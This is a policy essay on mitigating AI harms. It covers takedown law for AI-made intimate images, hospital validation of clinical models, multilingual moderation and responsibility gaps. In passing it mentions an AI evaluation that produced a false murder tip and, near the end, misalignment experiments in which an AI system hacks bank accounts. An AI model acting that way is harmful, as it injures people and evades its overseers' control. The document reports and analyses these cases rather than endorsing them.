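Victims have to provide less than either of X's forms required in the audit, since the list doesn't include official identification or a street address. A friend, lawyer or charity can also file the notice, so the victim may not have to look at the image again.

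The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. That is much shorter than three weeks, but it may still be too slow for a picture that spreads quickly. The audit cites research suggesting that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours.

The Act also requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". In an earlier trial for the audit, reporting one copy on X left a duplicate up, even when the same account had posted both. The requirement should help with such duplicates, but it probably doesn't cover a new AI image made from the same selfie, because the new image isn't an identical copy.

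The Federal Trade Commission (2026), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the removal duty since May 19, 2026, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 25 valid reports today, as X did in the audit, could owe about $1.3 million if each counted as a separate violation.

It is less clear whether the Act covers companies that make the image generators. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes a covered platform as a website, app or online service that provides a forum for user-generated content. According to Harlan and colleagues, the definition also covers services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. A social network with a built-in image generator is plainly covered for what its users post, but a program that gives a fake image only to the person who requested it may not be.

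The FTC has read the Act fairly broadly. Soon after enforcement began, it warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal of images on their sites. But a removal form is a weak remedy against a nudify tool. A victim can't report a picture she has never seen, and by the time she sees it, the user has probably saved it. The Act doesn't require these companies to stop making the images.

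### Compliance since May

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between May 12 and May 19, 2026. By the deadline, it had found a way to report AI-made intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some options were hard to find or required an account. Indicator also reports that ads for paid services can push the official forms further down in search results.

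There is still no good evidence on whether the platforms remove images on time. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months before the deadline. X promises on its help page to remove images within 48 hours, but it also had a policy against these images during the audit. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of that audit since the duty took effect.

The Act doesn't require platforms to publish figures on these reports, and most of the seven that Harlan and colleagues examined combine them with other nudity cases. Reddit is an exception. It received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. That percentage is hard to judge without knowing how many of the reports were valid.

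Victims also do much of the monitoring that enforcement relies on. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to file a complaint with the agency if an image is still up after 48 hours. To do this, victims have to check the post again and fill in another form. The agency does not appear to have brought a case against a platform under the Take It Down Act. Its guidance to companies, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests giving each report a number and sending status updates. Several survivors in Li and colleagues' interviews wanted this kind of communication, even when the news was bad, because they then knew when to try something else.

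Some victims also pay for help. In October 2026 the FTC announced a lawsuit against a company that sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images). The agency alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

### The risk of false reports

Fast removal helps real victims, but it also gives anyone who dislikes a lawful picture a way to try to get it removed. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the protection for mistaken removals encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". Pfefferkorn expects false reports against transgender people, sex workers who post consensual material, and political speech. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's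 blog, adds that the removal duty may cover more kinds of content than the criminal ban does.

As a rough example, suppose one report in ten is valid, and the FTC fines a platform for one in every hundred valid reports it ignores. Ignoring a report then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.01 × $53,088, or about $53. A single post is rarely worth that much to a platform, and the Act protects it from claims over removals made in good faith. The platform therefore has reason to remove the post without much investigation, even though nine in ten reports would be invalid. If the FTC hardly ever imposed fines, this incentive would mostly disappear, along with the benefit to victims.

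Supporters of fast removal reply that leaving a fake nude up is a worse mistake than removing a lawful picture. A platform can restore the lawful picture, but a fake nude that stays up for another day can spread to sites that never take anything down. Harlan and colleagues therefore want platforms to remove a reported image first and verify the claim afterwards, and to let the person who posted it appeal. One survivor whom Li and colleagues interviewed proposed a similar process based on a sworn statement, and wanted the accused to have a chance to respond because "I don't want this process to be abusable".

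The reply is persuasive only if the appeal works, and the Act doesn't require one. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims and has long campaigned for laws against this abuse, also criticised the Act for lacking safeguards against false complaints. Mistaken removals are already common in the broader category of adult nudity. Users appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta restored 750,000 items, or about 84%. People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate across all removals is probably much lower, but appeals can apparently correct many mistakes.

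Hiding the image immediately and deciding within two days would be a reasonable compromise. An honest poster would lose at most two days of visibility, which usually matters little but could be serious for someone who sells their own pictures or for a political post just before an election.

### Image fingerprints

A victim can avoid some repeat reports by giving platforms a hash, a short code derived from the image. With StopNCII.org, a free service run by the British charity South West Grid for Learning, the victim selects the image on their own phone or computer. Software on the device computes the hash and sends only that to the service, so the victim doesn't have to send the image to a stranger. Participating platforms compute hashes of their users' uploads and look for matches. They can then remove the image or block it before anyone sees it.

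A fingerprint of the image can save a victim a lot of work. Suppose a picture appears on six sites, and someone uploads it again three times on each. Reporting all 24 copies would take eight hours at 20 minutes each. If all six sites take part and the copies match the fingerprint, it could replace nearly all of those reports.

Sites join voluntarily, and small abusive ones have little reason to. The victim also needs a copy of the image, which excludes people who know a fake exists but can't find it. The service can't search private or encrypted messages. Some matching software can match a picture despite small changes, but a screenshot or an edited version may need its own fingerprint, and an edited video won't match the original.

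AI makes fingerprint matching less effective because an abuser with one photograph of a face can generate fifty different nudes, each with a different fingerprint. Matching still works well when many people share the same fake, but it works poorly when one person keeps making new ones.

Meta has announced that it will share fingerprints of images it has confirmed and removed, which would protect victims who have never heard of StopNCII. The FTC advises platforms to consider doing the same, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommended in May 2026 that platforms use fingerprint matching. Sharing also means that one platform's mistake can remove a lawful picture from several others. Harlan and colleagues ask platforms to review mistaken matches and publish figures on them. They are sympathetic to StopNCII, which Crockett has advised, but describe it as an incomplete remedy.

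### Blocking the image at its source

A developer can act before there is anything to report. When someone uploads a photograph and asks an image generator to undress the person in it, only the company running the generator sees the request. The company can't easily check whether that person has consented, but it doesn't have to if it refuses all such requests. Refusing them all would inconvenience a few people who want to edit pictures of themselves, but it would also prevent harm on a scale that reporting can't handle. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images within days of X adding its image editor to the main interface. If each report took 15 minutes, reporting them all would take 750,000 hours.

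App stores and search engines could make the specialised tools harder to find. Harlan and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found that the nudify apps appearing in its searches of Apple's and Google's stores had 483 million downloads in total. Both companies ban such apps, and enforcing those bans could stop users who wouldn't bother to install a model themselves.

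Lawmakers can require companies to block these images, but a broad ban may also cover lawful tools. In 2026, Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology that exempts general editing software requiring technical skill. xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but argues that the law is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad. A narrower law might cover only tools that undress identifiable people in photographs, though software makers and courts would still have to decide what counts as undressing.

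Even a well-enforced ban would not stop people from using models they have already downloaded. It would also do nothing about fakes already in circulation or real photographs posted by former partners. Victims would still need a working form for reporting these images and a platform that responds to their reports.

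## Local teams that adapt and monitor AI systems

A developer can fix some faults in an AI system once for every country, such as an image generator's ability to undress people in photographs, but other faults depend on where the system is used. A program that predicts infections may work well in one hospital and badly in another across town, and nobody can find that out without the second hospital's records. Finding these faults therefore falls to a local team, such as a hospital's analysts and nurses, a platform's regional staff, or a charity whose members speak the local language.

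### Why the same system fails in different places

One reason AI systems need local adaptation is that hospitals treat different patients. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* describes PERISCOPE, a set of models that predict infections after surgery. At two university hospitals with similar infection rates, the models became significantly better at distinguishing patients who would develop infections from those who would not after researchers updated them with local data. A third hospital had fewer infections, possibly because its surgeons performed different operations.

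Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an outside test in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63, far below its advertised performance. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

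A system can also get worse at the site where it is already in use. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that an algorithm used at Penn Medicine to predict which patients are likely to die became 7 percentage points less accurate during the covid-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss treatment with patients who needed that conversation. Some of those patients may have had unnecessary chemotherapy. A routine check revealed the problem, but Parikh said many institutions don't routinely monitor their tools.

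Staff working habits also affect how well an AI system works. If nurses on one ward enter temperatures as they take them and nurses on another enter them at the end of a shift, the same program may warn the second ward hours late. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) quotes Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, telling a 2024 conference that a hospital has to validate AI "in the situation in which it's being used".

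An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute extends this argument beyond medicine. It criticises governments and companies for focusing on testing models, when harm usually comes from models, people and institutions together. It compares this focus to the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Engineers built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay therefore recommends starting with a harm and working backwards to every point where somebody could prevent it.

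The essay's main example is sexual images made or shared without consent. This is a strong choice because whether a sexual image is abusive depends on whether the person shown agreed to it, and no test of the model can reveal that. Under the essay's proposal, compilers of training data would remove known abusive images, which protects every model trained on that data. Model developers would test outputs with help from groups that represent victims, and platforms would act on victims' reports.

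The example supports sharing the work among several parties more than it supports doing it locally, since most of these steps are the same everywhere. The essay also accepts that developers are well placed to block an output that is harmful in itself. Hospitals are a stronger example of the need for local testing because the evidence is in their own patients' records.

### Testing a purchased system

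Suppose a hospital wants to buy a sepsis warning system. The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body, has the hospital's team first consider whether there is a good reason to use AI for the job. The team then asks vendors how they tested their systems, on which patients, and whether they will test or adjust them on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients.

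Next, the team runs the chosen system on old records that show which patients developed sepsis. It counts the cases the system would have caught and the false alarms it would have raised, both overall and for groups such as older patients. The team can also run the system on current patients, without showing staff the alarms, to find out whether live data arrive late or incomplete.

The team then sets the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. The table uses invented figures for two hospitals that each admit 10,000 patients a year. At the low threshold, the system catches 85% of sepsis cases and flags 20% of patients without sepsis. At the high threshold, it catches 60% of cases and flags 5% of patients without sepsis.

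| Hospital and threshold | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Sepsis cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sepsis cases, low | 2,325 | 18% | 75 |
| 500 sepsis cases, high | 775 | 39% | 200 |
| 200 sepsis cases, low | 2,130 | 8% | 30 |
| 200 sepsis cases, high | 610 | 20% | 80 |

If a nurse needs ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the low threshold adds about two hours of nurses' work at the first hospital for each additional case it catches, and about five hours at the second. Both hospitals may think that worthwhile for a deadly illness, but at the second, 92% of alarms would be false, and nurses might start to ignore them. The vendor can't decide whether a hospital should use the low threshold without knowing how many nurses are on duty and what else they have to do.

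Moving the threshold can't make the model better at ranking patients. A model with an AUC of 0.63 ranks the wrong patient higher in about 37 of every 100 pairs at any threshold. To improve the ranking, someone has to change the model or its data.

Once the system is live, the team keeps comparing its alarms with diagnoses. A steady decline in accuracy is called drift, and it can come from new kinds of patients, new equipment or a change in how staff record information. The team also needs to decide in advance what result would make it suspend the system, who can switch it off, and how staff will look for sepsis afterwards. Staff need to prepare for working without the alarms because some may never have done so.

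### Cost, and the gap between hospitals

Few hospitals publish what this work costs, but there are some figures for the wider job of keeping AI running. *Paying for clinical AI* describes an academic health system that offered more than 2,400 clinicians DAX, a tool that drafts notes from recorded appointments. There was no apparent extra charge per user, but ten people worked on installation, training, support and troubleshooting. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $1 million a year, or a little over $400 per clinician. Only part of that is a mitigation burden, because much of it is support that any software needs.

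Hospitals that run AI on their own machines bear its costs more directly. In one case from the same paper, salaries exceeded $100,000 a year and the servers cost more than $200,000. Scientific American quotes Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asking hypothetically whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

Among US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and another 15% didn't know whether anyone had. A smaller share, 74%, had tested at least some models for bias, meaning differences in errors between groups of patients. These figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government analysis of a national hospital survey.

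Hospitals in a larger system did much better than independent ones. The testing figures below appear to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

| In 2024 | Members of a hospital system | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 86% | 37% |
| Of those, tested accuracy | 76% | 41% |
| Of those, tested for bias | 62% | 31% |
| Of those, monitored models in use | 62% | 38% |

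Independent hospitals were therefore less likely to use predictive AI, and those that did were less likely to test it. Affiliation is only a rough stand-in for wealth, but small and rural hospitals also tested less than large and urban ones.

The survey probably overstates local testing. Hospitals reported on their own practice, only about half of those invited responded, and the question counted tests on data from anywhere in a hospital's health system. A rural hospital could truthfully answer yes even if analysts had tested the model only on patients at the main city hospital in its system.

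Even with enough staff, a small hospital may have too few patients to detect drift. Suppose a model normally catches 80% of sepsis cases and this falls to 73%. At a hospital with 500 cases a year, the number caught would drop from about 400 to 365, which is very unlikely to be chance. At a hospital with 25 cases, it would drop from 20 to about 18, but even an unchanged model would catch 18 or fewer in more than one year out of five. Small hospitals need to pool their results with others or rely on the vendor to pool them.

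The workload of local teams is growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% the year before. Hospitals with any AI used it for more than nine purposes on average. Generated text can also be harder to monitor than a prediction, because staff can check a sepsis score against the patient's outcome within days, but someone has to read a machine-written discharge summary to discover that it left out a drug.

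### The 2025 guidance and the certification that followed

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published guidance on this work. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven parts, covering governance, patient privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and staff training.

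The guidance recommends that hospitals put someone with technical expertise in charge of overseeing AI and keep the governing board informed. Hospitals can use an existing quality or safety committee instead of creating a separate AI team. They should check tools that influence treatment more often than tools that help with paperwork, and agree in the contract who will do the monitoring. The guidance also recommends confidential, voluntary reports of AI-related incidents to an independent organisation, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

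This is a sensible list, but it leaves the hard decisions to each hospital, such as how many staff the work needs and what error rate should lead the hospital to withdraw a tool. In the announcement by CHAI (2025), chief executive Brian Anderson said the aim was to make responsible AI usable in hospitals "no matter their resource level".

In May 2026, CHAI released more detailed instructions in a set of governance playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the certification doesn't validate individual AI products. To earn it, a hospital must show that it has the people and procedures to look for faults, but its vendors don't have to show anything. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey network, announced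 that it was the first health system to be certified.

Smaller providers find this work harder. CHAI's slides for community health centres, posted online by the centres' New York State association, CHCANYS, list limited IT, stretched compliance teams, staff turnover and weak bargaining power with vendors. With CHAI's free worksheets and checklists, a clinic does not have to write its own policy, but it still needs someone to run the tests and a vendor willing to answer its questions.

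### Filters that work worse outside English

Developers of chatbots and social media platforms have far more labelled examples for training safety filters in English than in Amharic or Guarani. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) argues that language models misread irony, satire and reclaimed slurs, especially in less-represented languages and dialects. Models used for moderation can remove an activist's post while leaving up a threat against the same activist.

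Wisniak also warns that many platforms adapt the same few models. If one of those models treats posts about Palestine as terrorist content, every platform that uses it will make the same mistake unless the platform's staff find and correct it.

Suppose 95% of a platform's abusive posts are in English, and its filter catches 95% of those but only 60% of the rest. The filter still catches 93% of abusive posts overall. To see the gap, the company has to measure each language separately, which requires speakers of each language to label examples.

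Even in a language as widely spoken as Spanish, chatbots and search tools in the midterm voting test failed or refused to answer more than twice as often as in English. The tools may well do worse in smaller languages. But the test measured whether voters got an answer, not whether a filter catches abuse.

Regional staff and outside groups often supply context that AI systems miss, such as that a harmless-looking word has become an ethnic insult or that a slogan is a joke. Some groups also build their own systems. Wisniak describes projects such as Masakhane and Lelapa AI, which develop language technology for African languages, and reports that such smaller models perform comparably to larger ones in tasks like translation and judging the tone of a text. Those results are promising, but moderation also requires knowledge of local politics, which changes quickly.

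This help burdens the people who give it, and those best able to give it are often targets of the abuse. An activist who collects threats to show a platform what its filter missed has to read them again, much as a victim has to look at a fake nude again to report it. If the platform doesn't pay for the examples, it gets both labels and expertise for free.

### App makers and people who adapt open models

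A small company can build a chatbot without training its own model. It sends its users' messages to a developer's model through an API. This makes the company a deployer, with contractual duties and in some places legal ones, though it may have only a few staff and no safety specialist.

The Center for American Progress's *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) compared the policies of six large AI developers in August 2024. All six offered filters for harmful content, but app makers were generally free to leave them off. Only Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken its abuse monitoring. Instructions were scattered across help forums, technical pages and legal documents, so an app maker could easily miss a step.

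Reports of failures also tended to reach only the app maker. Snapchat's My AI used OpenAI's technology, but its users reported bad answers only to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require app makers to pass reports on. If fifty small apps each receive one complaint about the same fault, each may dismiss it as a one-off, and the model's developer never learns that there were fifty complaints. Policies may have changed since 2024, but any model developer that relies on app makers to collect complaints needs a way to receive them.

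People who adapt open models have even less support. They take a model whose weights are public and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 Americans who had made image models and shared them on sites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI, or in groups on the chat service Discord. The interviewees included a hair designer whose model produces Afro hair textures and a physiotherapist who makes teaching materials.

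These sites give creators usage policies, checklists and forms called model cards, which describe how a model was made and what its limits are. The creators mostly supported rules against obvious harm but had no clear way to verify that their own models were safe. They usually hadn't seen the original model's training data and couldn't control what later users did with their versions. Many relied on their own judgement and comments from their audience.

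Creators also used attribution tools, which record where a model came from, to protect themselves and build a reputation. Other members of their online communities influenced their sense of responsibility more than written policies did. This suggests that a checklist alone won't do much. However, the 19 volunteers interviewed can't represent all creators, and people who make abusive models were probably less willing to take part.

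That missing group matters because people have modified thousands of downloadable models to undress women. Someone who wants to make such a model can tick every box on a form. A well-meaning hobbyist may fill it in honestly without knowing whether the original model was trained on abusive images, which the original developer or the compiler of the data is better placed to check.

### What local teams need from developers

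Hospitals, platforms and app makers need much the same things from a developer.

| From the developer | What the team uses it for | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for each group or language | Finding likely weak points before launch | Testing everything from scratch |
| Notice of changes to the model | Repeating its tests before relying on the new version | Finding out when errors rise |
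| Logs showing the input, output and model version | Working out what went wrong | Screenshots and staff's memories |
| A contact who can act | Getting the fault fixed | Restricting the system or switching it off |

Notice of changes is especially important because an update can invalidate months of testing. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to set up a channel through which vendors announce updates and hospitals report faults. For clinical trials, *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* recommends keeping enough records to reconstruct every decision that AI influenced. It is also one of the few sources to recommend tracking the extra checking that AI creates for staff.

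Without the developer's help, a team can change how people use a system but usually can't repair the model. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting purchased tools to local patients only where the product and the law allow it. The buyer of a closed product normally can't retrain it or inspect its training data, and may not be able to refuse an update. The PERISCOPE researchers point out that even a hospital with full access would need many patient records and staff to clean them.

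### Local control and unpaid finishing work

Many communities would object if a distant company made every decision about how AI systems treat them. They also have relevant knowledge, such as how many false alarms a hospital's nurses can handle or which insults are dangerous in a particular language. The Knight essay adds that companies lack independence and don't represent the public, so people have less reason to trust decisions that companies make alone.

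The less flattering view is that developers sell an unfinished product and leave customers to complete it. A hospital pays for the software and then for the staff who check whether it works. It may also give the vendor data. *Paying for clinical AI* describes contracts that let vendors use patient records commercially without sharing the profits, so one hospital's records could improve a product that the vendor then sells to others. The committee that approved the tool may also become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure it had little power to prevent.

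Each view fits some of the work. Setting an alarm threshold involves a choice, and a hospital would lose something if the vendor made it. But no such choice is involved in discovering that a model fails on patients over 80, and if 500 hospitals each have to discover it, 499 are repeating work that the developer could have saved them by publishing one result.

Control also depends on having alternatives. Large health systems can demand test results from a vendor or switch to another one, and many build some of their own tools. In Richwine and colleagues' survey, hospitals that belonged to a health system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to develop their own predictive models, after adjustment for size and other characteristics. A small clinic whose AI came with its records software can't easily do any of these things, and its only choice may be whether to keep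 the tool on.

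## Whether this work entrenches developers' responsibility gaps

Hospital staff who catch a bad prediction before it reaches a patient prevent an injury, but they may also protect the vendor from a complaint or legal claim and reduce its incentive to improve the product. Some critics see the same pattern wherever people other than the developer deal with an AI system's failures. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list methods that shift control of risk to operators and users, and argue that many current approaches to AI safety end up "laundering responsibility for safety". The title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on a car industry that blamed crashes on reckless drivers.

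The entrenchment claim is that other people's mitigation work makes a developer's lack of accountability last longer. It assumes that the developer was responsible for the failure, an assumption philosophers have disputed for two decades.

### Theories of the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't, as when a candle explodes. A machine that learns in use disrupts this division because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory.

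Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody else controlled it either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, an option he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

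Matthias rejects human checking as a solution for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, because if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machine. Patients who ask a chatbot about a symptom because they can't easily see a doctor are in much the same position.

Unlike the lift, most chatbots don't rewrite their own rules. Their weights stay fixed between releases, but the developer still can't predict every answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap and argue that systems that don't learn can cause them too, because the systems are opaque or because so many people contribute to the result.

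| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A government agency that relies on a private company's system |
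| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm and able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who consider only a system's technical benefits |

Mitigation work can narrow one of these gaps and widen another. A hospital committee that studies its sepsis alarm helps doctors explain their decisions to patients. But if its work also convinces the vendor that hospitals will find any faults, the vendor may feel less need to look for them. The entrenchment argument is mainly about this loss of active responsibility.

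### True gaps and evasion

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that these gaps exist. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument, either the harm can be traced to a human, who is then responsible, or it can't, and the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly argue that no one is to blame for some harms and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest.

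*Find the Gap* objects that Tigard doesn't explain what justifies our practices of holding people responsible. It argues that these practices are justified because they help make people more responsible. On this view, there can be a good reason to make a developer answer for a failure it didn't foresee, because it will then look harder for such failures next time.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist, but only under narrow conditions. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. The engineer can't predict what the vehicle will do, but is still to blame when it injures someone. So there is a gap only if nobody was careless or malicious and the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. Königs thinks that people who believe in such gaps have yet to say when this happens,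 and that the gaps would be fairly harmless. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no sense. They disagree partly about words, since Königs uses "gap" for any absence of responsibility that a system's autonomy causes, and Champagne uses it for one that ought to trouble us.

Königs's condition separates a true gap from evasion, in which someone could answer for a harm but avoids doing so. If a carefully tested chatbot gives a new kind of dangerous advice, perhaps nobody is to blame. But if 500 users report the advice and the developer does nothing, the developer can no longer claim ignorance when another user follows it. Reports can therefore close a true gap, but only if they reach the developer. In 2024, complaints about Snapchat's My AI normally went only to Snapchat. A developer that avoids collecting complaints may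 also be careless, which would make its ignorance a poor excuse.

One study suggests that design decisions cause many of the failures that workers have to deal with. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to analyse workplace cases from a public incident database. They compared each system's traits with those that workers wanted for the same task. A lawyer drafting a contract, for example, needs a system that is precise rather than imaginative. They traced 83% of the incidents to such a mismatch, and attributed the mismatch to developers in 74% of the affected tasks.

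If that is right, few of these incidents were true responsibility gaps. But the study surveyed 197 developers who had not built the systems involved, and it attributed a mismatch to developers if this group preferred the trait that caused the problem. The 74% therefore reflects what developers tend to favour and doesn't establish fault in any particular incident.

### The moral crumple zone

Developers can evade responsibility more easily when someone else is available to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

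An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, lists people Elish places in this position: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been looking at a phone, but Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

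The driver was at fault, but the case still fits Elish's idea because Uber had designed a job in which someone had to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and intervene within seconds. Many people who do mitigation work have jobs like this. The nurse who dismissed an alarm or the clerk who approved a letter is easy to identify afterwards, while the engineer who chose the training data usually isn't. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that when nobody clearly deserves the blame, people may become more eager to find a scapegoat.

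### The entrenchment argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other people's mitigation work lowers the harm that a developer pays for or sees.
2. Developers invest in prevention according to the harm they pay for or see.
3. The people who do the mitigation work come to take the blame when it fails.
4. So developers continue to prevent too little harm and to answer for too little of it.

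The first two premises explain why a developer would leave a fault in place, and the third why public anger or a court might not correct this.

The first premise holds for work that nobody reports to the developer, such as when a voter corrects a wrong deadline or the police spam filter removes the false murder tip. But it is false when a report reaches the developer, because the report makes the harm more visible.

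The premise is only partly true of work that the developer pays for. OpenAI's payments to Sama covered some of the cost of labelling abusive text, but not the lasting distress that workers described. The premise therefore applies best to unpaid work and to the burdens of paid work that the payment does not cover.

### Testing the second premise with numbers

Suppose a fix would cost a developer $2 million and prevent $5 million of harm, for a net gain to society of $3 million. If other people bear 70% of the harm, the developer bears only $1.5 million of it, which is less than the fix would cost. A developer that considers only its own costs would then leave the fault in place.

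If *H* is the harm, *a* the share that others absorb and *F* the cost of the fix, such a developer makes the fix only when

(1 − *a*) × *H* > *F*.

| Share others absorb | Harm the developer faces | Does it make the fix? | Net gain society forgoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million | Yes | None |
| 50% | $2.5 million | Yes | None |
| 70% | $1.5 million | No | $3 million |
| 90% | $0.5 million | No | $3 million |

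Below the tipping point of 60%, the developer still makes the fix, though the people who absorb the harm may be suffering an injustice. Above it, society loses the whole benefit because the developer doesn't make the fix.

A developer that would have to pay for all the harm but hears of only 30% of it makes the same mistake, because it also estimates the harm at $1.5 million. It needs information about the rest of the harm, whereas a developer that knows about the harm but doesn't pay for it must be made to pay.

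The example assumes that other people suffer the harm or spend an equal amount dealing with it, but sometimes they can prevent it cheaply. If moderators avert $3.5 million of harm for $300,000, the remaining harm and their work cost $1.8 million. This is less than the fix would cost, so society does better without the fix, though the developer may still owe the moderators their wages. If the same work costs $1 million, the total is $2.5 million, and the fix would save society $500,000. The developer still won't make it, because it faces only the $1.5 million of remaining harm. The argument is therefore strongest where outsiders' work is expensive or ineffective, as when a victim has to report one new fake image after another.

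A developer's incentive to make the fix also depends on how long it expects to keep the product. If the $5 million of harm recurs every year, a developer that faces $1.5 million of it would recover the cost of the fix in 16 months. It should make the fix if it expects to keep the product for five years, but it has less reason to if it plans to replace the model in six months, unless the replacement would have the same fault.

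Real developers may not reason this way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Königs replies that careless developers still deserve blame, claims for damages and punishment, so the incentive remains. But he says explicitly that he means the penalties people may justly face, not those they actually face. A developer that deserves to be sued but never is has no financial reason to change, so his reply does not refute the second premise.

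There is little direct evidence that this work entrenches developers' responsibility gaps. Nobody appears to have measured how an AI developer's spending on prevention changes with the amount of harm it pays for. The closest evidence is about a social media platform. In Li and colleagues' audit, X acted on copyright reports, which carried a legal risk, but not on reports made under its own nudity policy.

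Other cases complicate the second premise. The false tip in Philadelphia cost Anthropic almost nothing directly, yet the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Concern for its reputation, its staff's convictions and the prospect of regulation may all have contributed. A company can also neglect a harm that later proves expensive. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX 8, before fatal accidents grounded the fleet for more than a year. Boeing's losses were enormous, but they came later and had seemed uncertain. The premise is plausible as a tendency if it covers reputation as well as money and refers to the losses a company expects.

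### Whom people blame

The third premise is partly a claim about psychology, and the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) bear on it. British and American participants read stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on causation, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome.

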